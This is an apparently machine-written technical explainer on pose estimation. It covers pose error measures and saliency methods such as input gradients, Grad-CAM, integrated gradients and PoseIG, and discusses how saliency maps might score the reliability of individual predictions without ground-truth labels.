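# Using saliency maps to estimate the reliability of predictions without labels

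## What does it mean to judge a prediction without its label?

A saliency map assigns each pixel of an image a number for its influence on one output of a neural network. People mostly use these maps to see what a network responds to, but they can also use them to judge whether a particular output is trustworthy. If a network that should locate an object responds mainly to the pixels around the object, its answer may be wrong, and an observer can notice this without knowing the right answer. Pose estimation, the task of finding the position and orientation of an object or a camera from an image, is a good task for testing this idea because the right answers are hard to obtain.

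*Self-supervised Learning Of Visual Pose Estimation Without Pose Labels* (Carlotti, Nava and Giusti, 2025) describes a neural network that uses a photograph taken by one small wheeled robot to estimate where another robot is and which way it faces. The images came from a laboratory with a tracking system, which recorded the true poses, and from a gym, a classroom and a break room without one, where the true poses are unknown. In the laboratory, a network trained on laboratory images had a median heading error of 17° and an average distance error of 24%. The same kind of network, trained on images from the other three rooms and tested in the laboratory, had errors of 55° and 60%. Its distance estimates were worse than always answering with the average pose from the laboratory training set, which would have given an error of 34%.

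Suppose the robot in the gym has to drive up to its partner. It has one image and one estimate, which may be excellent or useless. The robot can act on the estimate, or discard it and wait for the next frame.

The choice has consequences in real systems. *Markerless Robot Detection and 6D Pose Estimation for Multi-Agent SLAM* (Rüggeberg, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested pose estimates between planetary rovers on recordings from Mount Etna. When one rover recognises another, the estimate links their maps and corrects their positions. On a 42-minute drive, adding these estimates to an older system of printed markers cut one rover's position error from 1.57 to 1.13 metres. The other rover's error rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78 metres, which the researchers attribute to poor rotation estimates at very close range. The system already had a crude rejection rule that doesn't need the true pose.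 It discards detections whose bounding box has an odd shape or touches more than one edge of the image. Systems can also do more than reject estimates. *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures* (Schneider, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a grasping system that detects a failed estimate, attributes the failure to a source and applies a remedy for that source.

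### Poses, errors and missing labels

A full pose is called a "6D pose" because it has three numbers for position and three for orientation. The robots in the gym stay on a flat floor, so they need only two numbers for position and one for heading. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025), the report on a long-running public competition, represents the pose as a matrix $P = [R \mid t]$. The rotation matrix $R$ and the translation vector $t$ map a point $x$ on the object's 3D model to its position $Rx + t$ relative to the camera. Object pose estimation finds the pose of an object in view, while camera pose estimation, or visual localisation, finds the pose of the camera in a building or street that someone has already mapped.

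Networks estimate pose in two main ways. In direct regression, the network outputs the rotation $R$ and translation $t$. In the keypoint approach, it marks predefined points of the object in the image, and a geometric solver then finds the $R$ and $t$ for which the known 3D points, projected through the camera, land on the marked pixels (the Perspective-n-Point problem). Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, notes that recent work favours keypoints for their accuracy, partly because the structure of the space of rotations makes them hard for a network to regress. However, networks usually predict each keypoint independently, and errors in single points can carry through to the final pose. A saliency map explains an output of the network, so in the keypoint approach it can explain the keypoints but not directly the pose, which the solver computes.

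Write $\hat R$ and $\hat t$ for the estimate, and $R$ and $t$ for the truth. The rotation error is the single angle through which one would have to turn the estimated object to match the real one:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat R R^{\top}) - 1}{2}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}$$

It runs from 0° to 180°. The translation error is the distance between the two positions, $\lVert \hat t - t\rVert$. A third measure, ADD (average distance), folds both into one length. It places the object's 3D model $M$, made of $m$ points, once at the true pose and once at the estimated pose, and averages how far each point has moved:

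$$\mathrm{ADD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in M}\left\lVert (Rx+t)-(\hat R x+\hat t)\right\rVert$$

A common rule, used in the pose experiments of *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), counts an estimate as correct if ADD is below 10% of the object's diameter. When the rotation is exactly right, ADD equals the translation error. When only the rotation is wrong, whether the estimate passes depends on the object's shape. If a thin rod 20 cm long is rotated 17° about its middle, its points move 1.5 cm on average, which is within the 2 cm limit. A dumbbell of the same length fails under the same rotation because nearly all its surface is at the ends, so its points move almost 3 cm on average.

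Symmetric objects, such as a plain bowl, need a variant called ADD-S because they can look the same when rotated. ADD-S measures the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other copy of the object. The BOP competition uses newer measures that account for symmetry or compare only the visible part of the object.

A prediction fails if its error exceeds a limit that someone has chosen. Carlotti and colleagues count an estimate as good if it is within 1 metre and 45° of the true pose. They chose these limits so that a network trained on true poses would score above 90%. Their laboratory network scores 70%. If the angular limit were 10°, more than half of the same estimates would fail, because their median error is 17°.

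All these formulas need the true pose, which is hard to obtain. A person can see that a photograph contains a cat, but can't tell the cat's exact distance and orientation. *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (Govi, Sapienza and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and describes the usual solutions, which are to render synthetic images, whose poses are known, or to fix the object to a board of printed markers and calculate its pose from theirs. Another solution is a tracking system. *Learning to Estimate the Pose of a Peer Robot* (Carlotti, Nava and Giusti, 2024), an earlier study with the same kind of robot, used 18 infrared cameras to cover an area of 4 by 4 metres. The resulting labels are not always right, so some predictions appear wrong only because their labels are. *ProgressLabeller* (2022) shows samples from two public datasets in which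 the labelled outline visibly misses the object, and *I Like to Move It* (2020) reports poor annotations in several video sequences of a standard dataset.

### Three questions that look alike

The question for the robot in the gym is whether this one estimate is accurate. A reliability score addresses this by giving each prediction a number that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be accurate. A filter then rejects every prediction whose score falls below a threshold.

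An engineer about to send fifty robots into the gym wants to know what share of their estimates will be accurate there. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) calls this unsupervised model evaluation, which means estimating a trained model's accuracy on an unlabelled test set. One method, summarised in *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023), learns a threshold on the network's confidence and takes the fraction of new images above it as the estimated accuracy. Even if the method correctly gives 70%, that figure doesn't show which 30% of the estimates a robot should discard. A score can also rank a batch perfectly from worst to best without showing how many estimates are accurate.

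*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that, in dataset-level estimation, evidence drawn only from the model under evaluation becomes less reliable when the data change, because the model's predictions are biased. Saliency maps have the same problem because they are computed from the model being evaluated.

Whether a model will stay accurate when the scene changes is a separate question from whether a single prediction is correct. In Linemod, a standard dataset for object pose, the objects sit on marker boards that are visible in both the training and test images. A network could learn to read an object's pose from the markers. Govi and colleagues suspected this kind of shortcut, a cue that gives right answers in the training data but that the network should not rely on. Such a network might be accurate on every Linemod test image and fail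 when the object is on a kitchen table. Saliency on the markers would then be a good warning about the kitchen table, but a false alarm if taken as a sign that the prediction on a Linemod image is wrong. Much of the appeal of background saliency comes from this warning about changed scenes, which is easy to mistake for a warning about a single prediction.

A "label-free" method judges an image without the true answer for that image, but it usually relies on labels elsewhere. Chan's failure detector needs no true pose at test time, but it learns from a small calibration set with known poses. Dataset-level methods often use labels too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes methods that reweight labelled reference data to resemble the new data, assuming that the relation between input and label has stayed the same. Computing a saliency map requires no pose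 labels, but choosing a threshold requires them if the user wants to know how many failures it will miss. A threshold that suits the laboratory may not suit the gym.

### An evaluator from 2012

*Has My Algorithm Succeeded?* (Jammalamadaka, Zisserman and colleagues, 2012) gives an early and very clear example of an algorithm that judges another's output. It presents evaluators for human pose estimators, which are programs that find a person's head, torso and arms in a picture and draw them as a stick figure. ("Pose" here means that flat layout, not six numbers.) The paper cites earlier work on predicting failure in face recognition, and it distinguishes its goal from methods that predict performance from statistics of whole datasets, which cannot judge a single image.

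They ran four published pose estimators on annotated images and scored the error of each estimated pose from 0 to 1, counting anything below 0.3 as a success. They then trained a linear classifier to separate successes from failures using 59 features. Forty-nine came from the estimator's output and mostly measured how peaked or spread out its probabilities for each body part were. The other ten described the detection window, such as how much of it extended past the edge of the image or overlapped with a neighbouring window. The trained classifier could then judge poses in images without annotations.

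They compared the evaluator's score with the estimator's own score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks as less reliable than a randomly chosen success (50% is guessing). The evaluator raised AUROC from 56.2% to 90.0% for the estimator with the least informative score, but only from 78.4% to 81.5% for the most accurate of the four. These figures include windows that contained no person. When those windows were excluded, the evaluators reached 77.0% to 88.8%, so part of their success in the full test came from spotting bad detections rather than bad poses.

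The features included the average strength of edges in the window, meant to capture background clutter, but the classifier gave it little weight. A busy background was not in itself much of a sign of error. Saliency is used to check something narrower, whether the background affected the output.

In *Can You Trust Your Pose?*, Ferranti, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to cameras and treated "pose confidence estimation" as a research question of its own. They too learned their score from labelled poses and proposed accepting an estimate only when its score was above a threshold. Chan (2026) still described failure detection for 6D object pose as relatively understudied.

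### The saliency hypothesis

The hope behind a saliency-based score is that one observation, how much of the network's response lies off the target, can do some of the work of those 59 features. (The target is the object whose pose the network should find; all other pixels are background.) The argument has two links:

1. If the saliency map is strong on the background, the network relies on the background.
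2. If the network relies on the background, its estimate is more likely to be wrong.

A saliency map can misdescribe the network by marking only the target when the prediction also relies on something else. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two ways of drawing maps for a network that recognises hand signs. One produced maps that closely followed the fingers. But when the researchers masked everything outside the region it marked, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The network had been using the whole hand and some of its surroundings, and the other method's broader maps showed this more accurately.

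Reliance on the background is an imperfect sign of error. On Linemod the background carries real information about the pose, so a network that uses it may be right for a bad reason. A system can also be wrong while using only the target. One method that Carlotti and colleagues tested cuts the robot out of the image and matches it against rendered views. It located the robot in the image more precisely than any other method they tried, with a median error of 13 pixels, but its median heading error was 72°. The researchers traced the heading error, which no measure of background saliency would detect, to image features that are nearly the same for the robot and its mirror image.

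Saliency may also predict error only weakly if both links are imperfect. Suppose saliency correlates with reliance at 0.6 and reliance with error at 0.6. If the relations are linear and saliency is related to error only through reliance, saliency correlates with error at 0.36. A score can also work when neither link holds. Carlotti and colleagues saw large errors when the robot was far away. A distant robot also covers few pixels, so more of the saliency can fall outside it. A filter could then reject many bad estimates just by rejecting images in which the robot is small, and a good result would not prove that the network had relied on the gym wall.

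The discussion so far assumes that the image should be divided into target and background, which is right for object pose. Camera localisation has no target to separate from the rest, because walls, doorways and shop fronts throughout the scene fix the camera's position. Ferranti and colleagues show a case in which 1,247 matched points were consistent with a camera position that was 13.6 metres off. Most of the points lay on a ceiling, a legitimate part of the scene whose repeating pattern looked alike in different places. For localisation, it is often more useful to separate things that stay put from things that move. *Unsupervised Metric Relocalization Using Transform Consistency Loss* (2020) checks its learned saliency weights this way on simulated street scenes, dividing each object class's share of the weight by its share of the image. A class that fills half the image but gets a quarter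 of the weight scores 0.5. Passing cars should score low.

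## How is a saliency map computed for a network that outputs a pose?

Most saliency methods use derivatives. A neural network computes its output from the image in a forward pass. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the image, and gives the derivative of one output number with respect to every pixel. Training also uses backward passes, so standard software already supports them.

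### The input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these derivatives as a saliency map for image classifiers. A classifier gives each class $c$ a score $S_c(I)$ for the image $I$. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

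$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. A colour pixel has three entries, and Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. A high value means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. This needs no label, because the user can differentiate the score of whichever class the network ranks highest.

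### Choosing what to differentiate

A pose network outputs several numbers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ rather than class scores, so it has no highest-scoring class. Each output has its own derivative with respect to each pixel, and these derivatives form the Jacobian matrix $J$, with one row per output and one column per pixel. A saliency map has only one number per pixel, so computing it requires choosing how to reduce the rows of $J$ to one.

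Take a network with two outputs and an image of three pixels, A, B and C:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\-3&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Brightening pixel A raises $y_1$ and lowers $y_2$ by the same amount. Pixel B has no effect, and pixel C raises both outputs slightly. The map depends heavily on what one differentiates:

| Quantity differentiated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| the sum $y_1+y_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
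| the norm $\lVert y\rVert$, when $y=(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| the norm $\lVert y\rVert$, when $y=(1,-1)$ | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| each output separately, then the L2 norm per pixel | 4.24 | 0 | 1.41 |

Adding the outputs first removes pixel A from the map, although A has the largest influence on the pose. Taking the L2 norm of each column keeps A, with a value of $\sqrt{3^2+(-3)^2}=4.24$. If A lies on the background and C on the target, the sum puts all of the saliency on the target, while the L2 norm puts three quarters of it on the background.

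Computing the saliency map for a single coordinate of the pose is reasonable when that coordinate is the one of interest, such as the distance to an object a robot is about to grasp. The map won't show parts of the input that affect only the other coordinates.

The norm of the output has a less obvious defect, which is that its gradient, $y^{\top}J/\lVert y\rVert$, measures only how pixels move the output towards or away from the origin. For an object's translation relative to the camera, the norm is the estimated distance, so the saliency map leaves out pixels that only shift the estimate sideways. In camera localisation, the origin is an arbitrary point on a map. Suppose the two outputs in the example are coordinates on a floor plan, in metres. Moving the origin by 2 metres along the second axis changes the output from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ and moves all the saliency from pixel C to pixel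 A, even though the network, the image and the estimated place are the same. The Jacobian does not change, because the derivative of a constant shift is zero.

Many keypoint networks output a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a grid of scores for where the point might be. The score at the peak is another scalar that can be differentiated without a label. However, this score measures how strongly the network favours that location, and changing a pixel can shift the peak sideways without changing its height. The location of the maximum has no useful derivative, because it stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. A soft-argmax solves this problem by averaging all grid positions with weights that grow steeply with the score, which gives a location that moves smoothly.

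### PoseNet and the training loss

The training loss is a single number too, and an early pose network used it. Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015), in *PoseNet*, trained a network to find the camera's pose from one photograph of a known street or room. It outputs a position $\hat t$ and a quaternion $\hat q$, four numbers that encode a rotation once they are scaled to unit length. With $t$ and $q$ as the true values, the loss is

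$$L=\lVert \hat t-t\rVert+\beta\left\lVert \frac{\hat q}{\lVert\hat q\rVert}-q\right\rVert$$

and the saliency of a pixel is the magnitude of the derivative of $L$ with respect to it. The maps were strongest on features such as windows and spires and weak on pedestrians. They also covered large plain areas of road, grass and sky. Kendall and colleagues suggest that these plain areas may carry more information than the brightest points, because the effect of a group of pixels is the sum of their saliency values. Strictly, the sum is an upper limit, since the map discards the signs and the effects of neighbouring pixels can cancel.

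PoseNet's maps require the true pose. The derivative of the position error $\lVert\hat t-t\rVert$ with respect to pixel $i$ is $u^{\top}J_i$, where $J_i$ is the pixel's column of the position Jacobian and $u$ is the unit vector from the true position to the estimated one. The position part of the map therefore shows sensitivity along the direction of the error, which is unknown without a label. Substituting the estimate for the true pose doesn't help, because the loss is then at its minimum, where the norm has no derivative and its square has a derivative of zero for every pixel. The maps can help explain errors on a test set with known poses, but a robot in an unlabelled gym could not compute them.

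### Metres, radians and redundant numbers

Combining the Jacobian per pixel raises a question of units. Translation is in metres and rotation in radians, so a map that covers both needs an exchange rate $\lambda$:

$$s_i=\sqrt{\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat t}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert^2+\lambda^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated rotation and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. Suppose a small change to one pixel shifts the estimated position by 0.01 metres, and the same change to a second pixel changes the estimated rotation by 0.02 radians. With $\lambda=1$, the second pixel has twice the saliency of the first. If translations were stored in millimetres instead, the first pixel would have 500 times the saliency of the second.

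The rate $\lambda$ is the number of metres that count as much as one radian. For an object, the radius is a sensible value, because turning the object by a small angle moves a point on its surface by at most about the radius times that angle. PoseNet's $\beta$ has the same role in the loss. Kendall and colleagues tuned it so that position and orientation errors would weigh about equally. The best values ran from 120 to 750 indoors and from 250 to 2000 outdoors, so one rate will not suit every scene. Keeping separate maps for translation and rotation avoids having to choose a rate.

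Rotation brings a further complication, because networks often describe it with more numbers than it needs. A quaternion has four numbers for three degrees of freedom. The network outputs a raw vector $z$, and a fixed step, the decoder, scales it to unit length, so $z$ and $2z$ give the same rotation. A pixel that only stretches $z$ cannot affect the pose, but it gets saliency if one differentiates the raw numbers. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, therefore differentiate the decoded output. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $z$ and $p=z/\lVert z\rVert$, the Jacobian of the decoded output is

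$$\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\left(I-pp^{\top}\right)J$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets removes the part of each column that only stretches $z$.

They tested this on artificial images in which the left half encodes a direction in space and the right half encodes only the length of the output vector. Separate branches of the network process the two halves, so the right half cannot change the predicted direction. Maps computed from the raw outputs still put 49% to 72% of their saliency on the right half, depending on the method, while maps computed from the decoded output put less than 0.1% there. This setup was designed as a worst case. When a single network processed the whole image, the gap almost disappeared for two of the three methods.

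Their experiment with real photographs is more informative about how to combine outputs. The network estimated the rotation of objects in PASCAL3D+, a standard dataset, by producing six raw numbers that a decoder turns into a rotation matrix. The researchers blacked out the most salient pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, and measured how much the estimated rotation changed. A larger change means that the map found pixels that matter. The average change was 63.0° when the map combined all outputs through the decoder and 48.9° when it used the sum of the six raw numbers. A map that used the sum of the decoded matrix's entries did no better than the raw sum, at 49.2°, even though it ignores stretching, as the first map does. Most of the drop from 63.0° therefore came from adding the outputs together, as in the three-pixel example.

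Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that any fixed smooth scalar function of a vector output has at least two directions at which it misses every change of direction. For the sum of a quaternion's four numbers, one of these directions corresponds to a 120° turn about the diagonal axis. Using all the quaternion outputs gave an average gain of 8.8° on a small network, but the comparison on a larger one was inconclusive. All of these experiments concern rotation alone, so they don't show how to weight rotation against translation.

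### Grad-CAM, for classes and for poses

Input gradients give every pixel a value, but the maps are often speckled and hard to read. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of feature maps $A^k$. Each map is a small grid that shows where in the image the network has detected one learned pattern. Layers after this one usually discard the spatial layout, and earlier layers respond to simpler patterns such as edges.

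The method generalises a calculation that is exact for one kind of classifier. Suppose the network averages each feature map over its $Z$ cells and then takes a weighted sum to get the score of class $c$. Swapping the order of the sums gives

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^cA^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket is the contribution of cell $(i,j)$ to the score, apart from the factor $1/Z$. Most networks have no such weights $w_k^c$, because more layers lie between the feature maps and the score. Grad-CAM replaces them with the average gradient over the cells:

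$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

For the simple classifier, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, because cells that lower the score of one class probably belong to an object of another class.

The saliency map is coarse. On the networks they used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A distant robot can fit inside one cell. Enlarging the map to the size of the image spreads that robot's saliency over the wall behind it, so a measurement of background saliency would include some of the robot's.

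Selvaraju and colleagues allow Grad-CAM to use any differentiable output in place of the class score, but its averaging and ReLU suit classes better than poses. Govi and colleagues changed three steps when they applied Grad-CAM to the rotation output of EfficientPose, a network that detects objects and regresses their poses.

EfficientPose makes an initial estimate of the rotation and then adds small corrections, which makes it hard to pick one correct feature map. The first change is therefore to join the feature maps of the three convolutional layers before the initial estimate into one stack $F_1,F_2,\dots$, leaving out the corrections, which may be close to zero.

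They also replaced the average gradient with the gradient's L2 norm over the cells, so that gradients of opposite sign don't cancel. If a feature map has a gradient of $+2$ in one cell, $-2$ in another and zero elsewhere, the average gradient is zero and the feature map contributes nothing to the result. The L2 norm is 2.83, so the feature map still contributes.

Finally, they took the absolute value in place of the ReLU. A negative gradient for a class is evidence against that class, but for an angle it only means a turn in the other direction. With $r$ as the rotation output, the full method is

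$$\alpha_k=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial F_{k,ij}}\right)^2},\qquad L=\sum_k\left|\alpha_kF_k\right|$$

With these changes, positive and negative contributions in the same cell no longer cancel as they do in the original formula and in the network's output, so a cell can be bright even if its effects on the rotation add up to almost nothing. The formula also treats $r$ as one number, although EfficientPose outputs three numbers for rotation, and Govi and colleagues do not state how they combine them. TensorFlow, a deep-learning library, sums the gradients of the outputs when a user differentiates a vector. If they relied on this, the gradients of different outputs could cancel, even though the L2 norm prevents cancellation between cells.

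Bin Zaqy and Bent interpret the difficulty of choosing a feature map as a case of their decoder problem. This seems doubtful, because EfficientPose describes a rotation with only as many numbers as it has degrees of freedom (three), so the decoder has nothing to discard.

Govi and colleagues also used plain input gradients, taken from the candidate pose in which the network was most confident. They averaged the three colour channels instead of taking the largest magnitude. Both kinds of map marked parts of the background on Linemod.

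### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the network only near a single image, so it can be zero for a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

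Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the result is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the whole change in the output. In general, the values of all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the user can check that the pixel values still add up to roughly $F(x)-F(x')$.

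For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline, because a black image shows no object and the class score is close to zero. A pose network has no such neutral output, since it still outputs a position for a black image, and that position depends on arbitrary details of training. If $F$ is a position coordinate, the integrated gradients of all the pixels sum to the difference between a meaningful estimate for the input image and an arbitrary one for the black image.

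A black baseline also distorts the map, because the factor $x_i-x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel. A black robot on a pale floor would get no saliency, and the floor would get all of it. Someone using the map to judge reliability would then reject the estimate even if the network had relied on the robot.

### PoseIG

*Analyzing and Diagnosing Pose Estimation with Attributions* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PoseIG, which adapts integrated gradients to networks that locate the joints of human hands and bodies. Its baseline is a heavily blurred copy of the input rather than a black image, and the path gradually sharpens this copy into the original. Blurring keeps the rough colours but removes the edges and outlines, which are important for pose. To show why the choice of baseline matters, He and colleagues painted the area of a person black in one photograph and white in another.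 The map failed to highlight the person when the baseline was the same colour as the paint. The blurred baseline avoided this bias.

PoseIG compares networks that output heatmaps with networks that output coordinates. It converts every output to joint coordinates, using a soft-argmax for the heatmaps, so that it differentiates the same kind of quantity for each network. This conversion is necessary because even a single network gives different saliency maps depending on which form of its output is differentiated.

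The last ingredient turns the coordinates into one number that behaves like a class probability. For joint $k$, with estimate $\hat j_k$ and true position $j_k$, He and colleagues define an approximate likelihood

$$S_k=e^{-c\lVert\hat j_k-j_k\rVert^2},\qquad c=0.3$$

$S_k$ equals 1 for a perfect estimate and falls towards 0 as the error grows. PoseIG averages the gradient of $S_k$ along the path from the blurred image to the sharp one, then multiplies this average by the difference between the two images.

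As a check, they altered each pixel in proportion to its saliency. The joint's error changed 1.6 to 5.2 times as much as when they used a randomised map with the same range of values. However, multiplying by $x_i-x_i'$ is correct for a straight-line path, and a pixel does not change at a constant rate as the blur shrinks, so the values need not add up exactly to the change in $S_k$.

A larger obstacle to judging unlabelled images is that $S_k$ contains the true position $j_k$, so the published version of PoseIG needs the label, as PoseNet's loss does. One can replace $j_k$ with the network's own final estimate. For a plain gradient, this substitution gives zero everywhere, because $S_k$ is at its maximum at the original image. But PoseIG averages gradients along a path from a blurred image to the original. If the blurred image produces a different estimate, $S_k$ starts low and rises to 1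 along the path, so the averaged gradient is generally not zero.

The substitution might even help with bad estimates. If distances are in pixels, the likelihood is 0.30 at an error of 2 pixels and 0.0006 at 5. When an estimate stays 20 pixels from the truth along the whole path, $S_k$ and its gradient are practically zero, so the published method produces an almost blank map for the predictions that a filter should catch.

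### SmoothGrad and the cost of each method

The gradient of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) reduces this fluctuation by adding random noise to copies of the image and averaging the saliency maps of the copies. It works with any gradient method, including integrated gradients. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, gives the recommended settings as about 50 copies and noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. To measure background saliency, it is better to average the signed gradients before taking their magnitudes. If the gradient of a wall pixel flips between $+1$ and $-1$ from copy to copy, the signed average is near 0, while the average magnitude is 1.

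The methods differ greatly in cost. For a network with $m$ outputs:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of one number | 1 | 1 |
| Input gradient of all outputs, combined per pixel | 1 | $m$ |
| Grad-CAM for one number | 1 | 1, stopping at the feature maps |
| Integrated gradients or PoseIG for one number, $n$ steps | $n$ | $n$ |
| SmoothGrad on the input gradient of one number, $N$ copies | $N$ | $N$ |

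The number of steps $n$ depends on the network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient for AlexNet, an older classifier. PoseNet needed 5 milliseconds for a forward pass on 2015 hardware. If a backward pass takes about as long, computing an input gradient takes 10 milliseconds for one output, and combining the gradients of all seven outputs takes 40. Integrated gradients with 100 steps take one second for a single output unless the hardware runs the steps in parallel. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so a robot that checks every frame is largely limited to the faster methods.

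Another approach, which needs no backward passes, is to cover part of the image with a patch, run the network again, and record how far the pose moves. Bin Zaqy and Bent did this for a network that estimates where a person is looking, which took 169 forward passes per image. Blacking out the pixels that this method ranked highest moved the estimate by 11.0° on average, compared with 9.5° for those ranked highest by Grad-CAM through the decoder. They compared the methods on only one trained network, but the result suggests that the map that requires less computation is not always better.

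### Vision transformers

Most of the methods above date from the time of convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and combines information across tokens in its attention layers. Input gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need only derivatives, so their formulas stay the same. *HiLRP* (2026) points out that Grad-CAM cannot be applied directly because it assumes a final spatial feature map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, which treats the grid of patch tokens as the feature map.

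Many vision transformers compute their output from one extra token, the class token. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens can no longer affect that output, so their gradients are zero. The saliency map therefore has to use patch tokens from before that layer.

Averaging the gradients is also riskier in a transformer than in a convolutional network that averages its last feature maps before a simple output layer. In such a convolutional network, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's average loses nothing. In a transformer, the class token draws on the patches unequally, so their gradients can differ. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the average. Bin Zaqy and Bent compared the two methods on networks that estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. The results were identical on three convolutional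 networks. On a transformer, deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as most salient moved the estimate by 0.73 hours, while deleting those that HiResCAM marked moved it by 1.46 hours.

Transformers also have attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. Attention rollout combines these weights across all layers into a map. It needs only a forward pass, but the map doesn't depend on the output being explained, so position and rotation get the same one. Newer methods weight the attention by gradients to make the map specific to one output. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested both kinds of method on a classifier by removing the 196 patches of each image one by one, once starting with the most salient and once with the least salient. The score is the difference between the two resulting curves, so a random order would score about zero. Attention rollout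 scored 0.27, an existing method that uses gradients scored 0.37, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38.

*DAVE* (2026) builds a saliency map by decomposing a transformer's gradient, and *HiLRP* reports that none of the earlier methods it tested was reliable on every family of vision transformers. Both papers study classifiers, but Bin Zaqy and Bent included a transformer in their pose experiments on PASCAL3D+. For that transformer, the benefit of differentiating through the decoder depended on which variant of Grad-CAM they used.

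## How does a saliency map become a reliability score?

Govi and colleagues interpreted their saliency maps by eye, but a filter needs one number for each prediction. That number can measure the saliency's position relative to the target, the map's shape, or how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. It can also come from a second model trained on saliency maps.

Below, $s_i\ge 0$ is the saliency magnitude at pixel $i$, and $N$ is the number of pixels. The target mask $M$ is the set of pixels that the user considers part of the target, and $a=|M|/N$ is the fraction of the image it covers.

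### Location scores

The on-target share is the fraction of all saliency that lies inside the mask:

$$p=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}s_i}{\sum_{i}s_i}$$

The share $p$ has several names. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call it relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) calls the share inside a box the "energy game". Kibria and Lafond (2026) report the background fraction, $1-p$, in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*.

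The formula needs one non-negative number per pixel, but a gradient gives three signed numbers for a colour pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and could report the best one for each saliency method because they knew which objects mattered in their test images. Someone judging unlabelled images has to choose the rule in advance. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, count only positive values. For a pose, absolute values make more sense, and Govi and colleagues used them when they adapted Grad-CAM.

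A few extreme pixels can dominate the share. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that plain gradient maps came out best on one network for this reason, and it therefore counts pixels instead of adding up their saliency. If the mask contains $K$ pixels, let $T_K$ be the $K$ most salient pixels in the image. The score is the fraction of them that lie on the target:

$$r=\frac{|T_K\cap M|}{K}$$

Suppose a target covers 400 pixels, a single pixel on the wall has as much saliency as all 400 together, and the rest of the image has none. The on-target share is then 0.5, but $r$ is 399/400. The drawback of $r$ is that it would still be 399/400 if the wall pixel were only slightly more salient than each target pixel.

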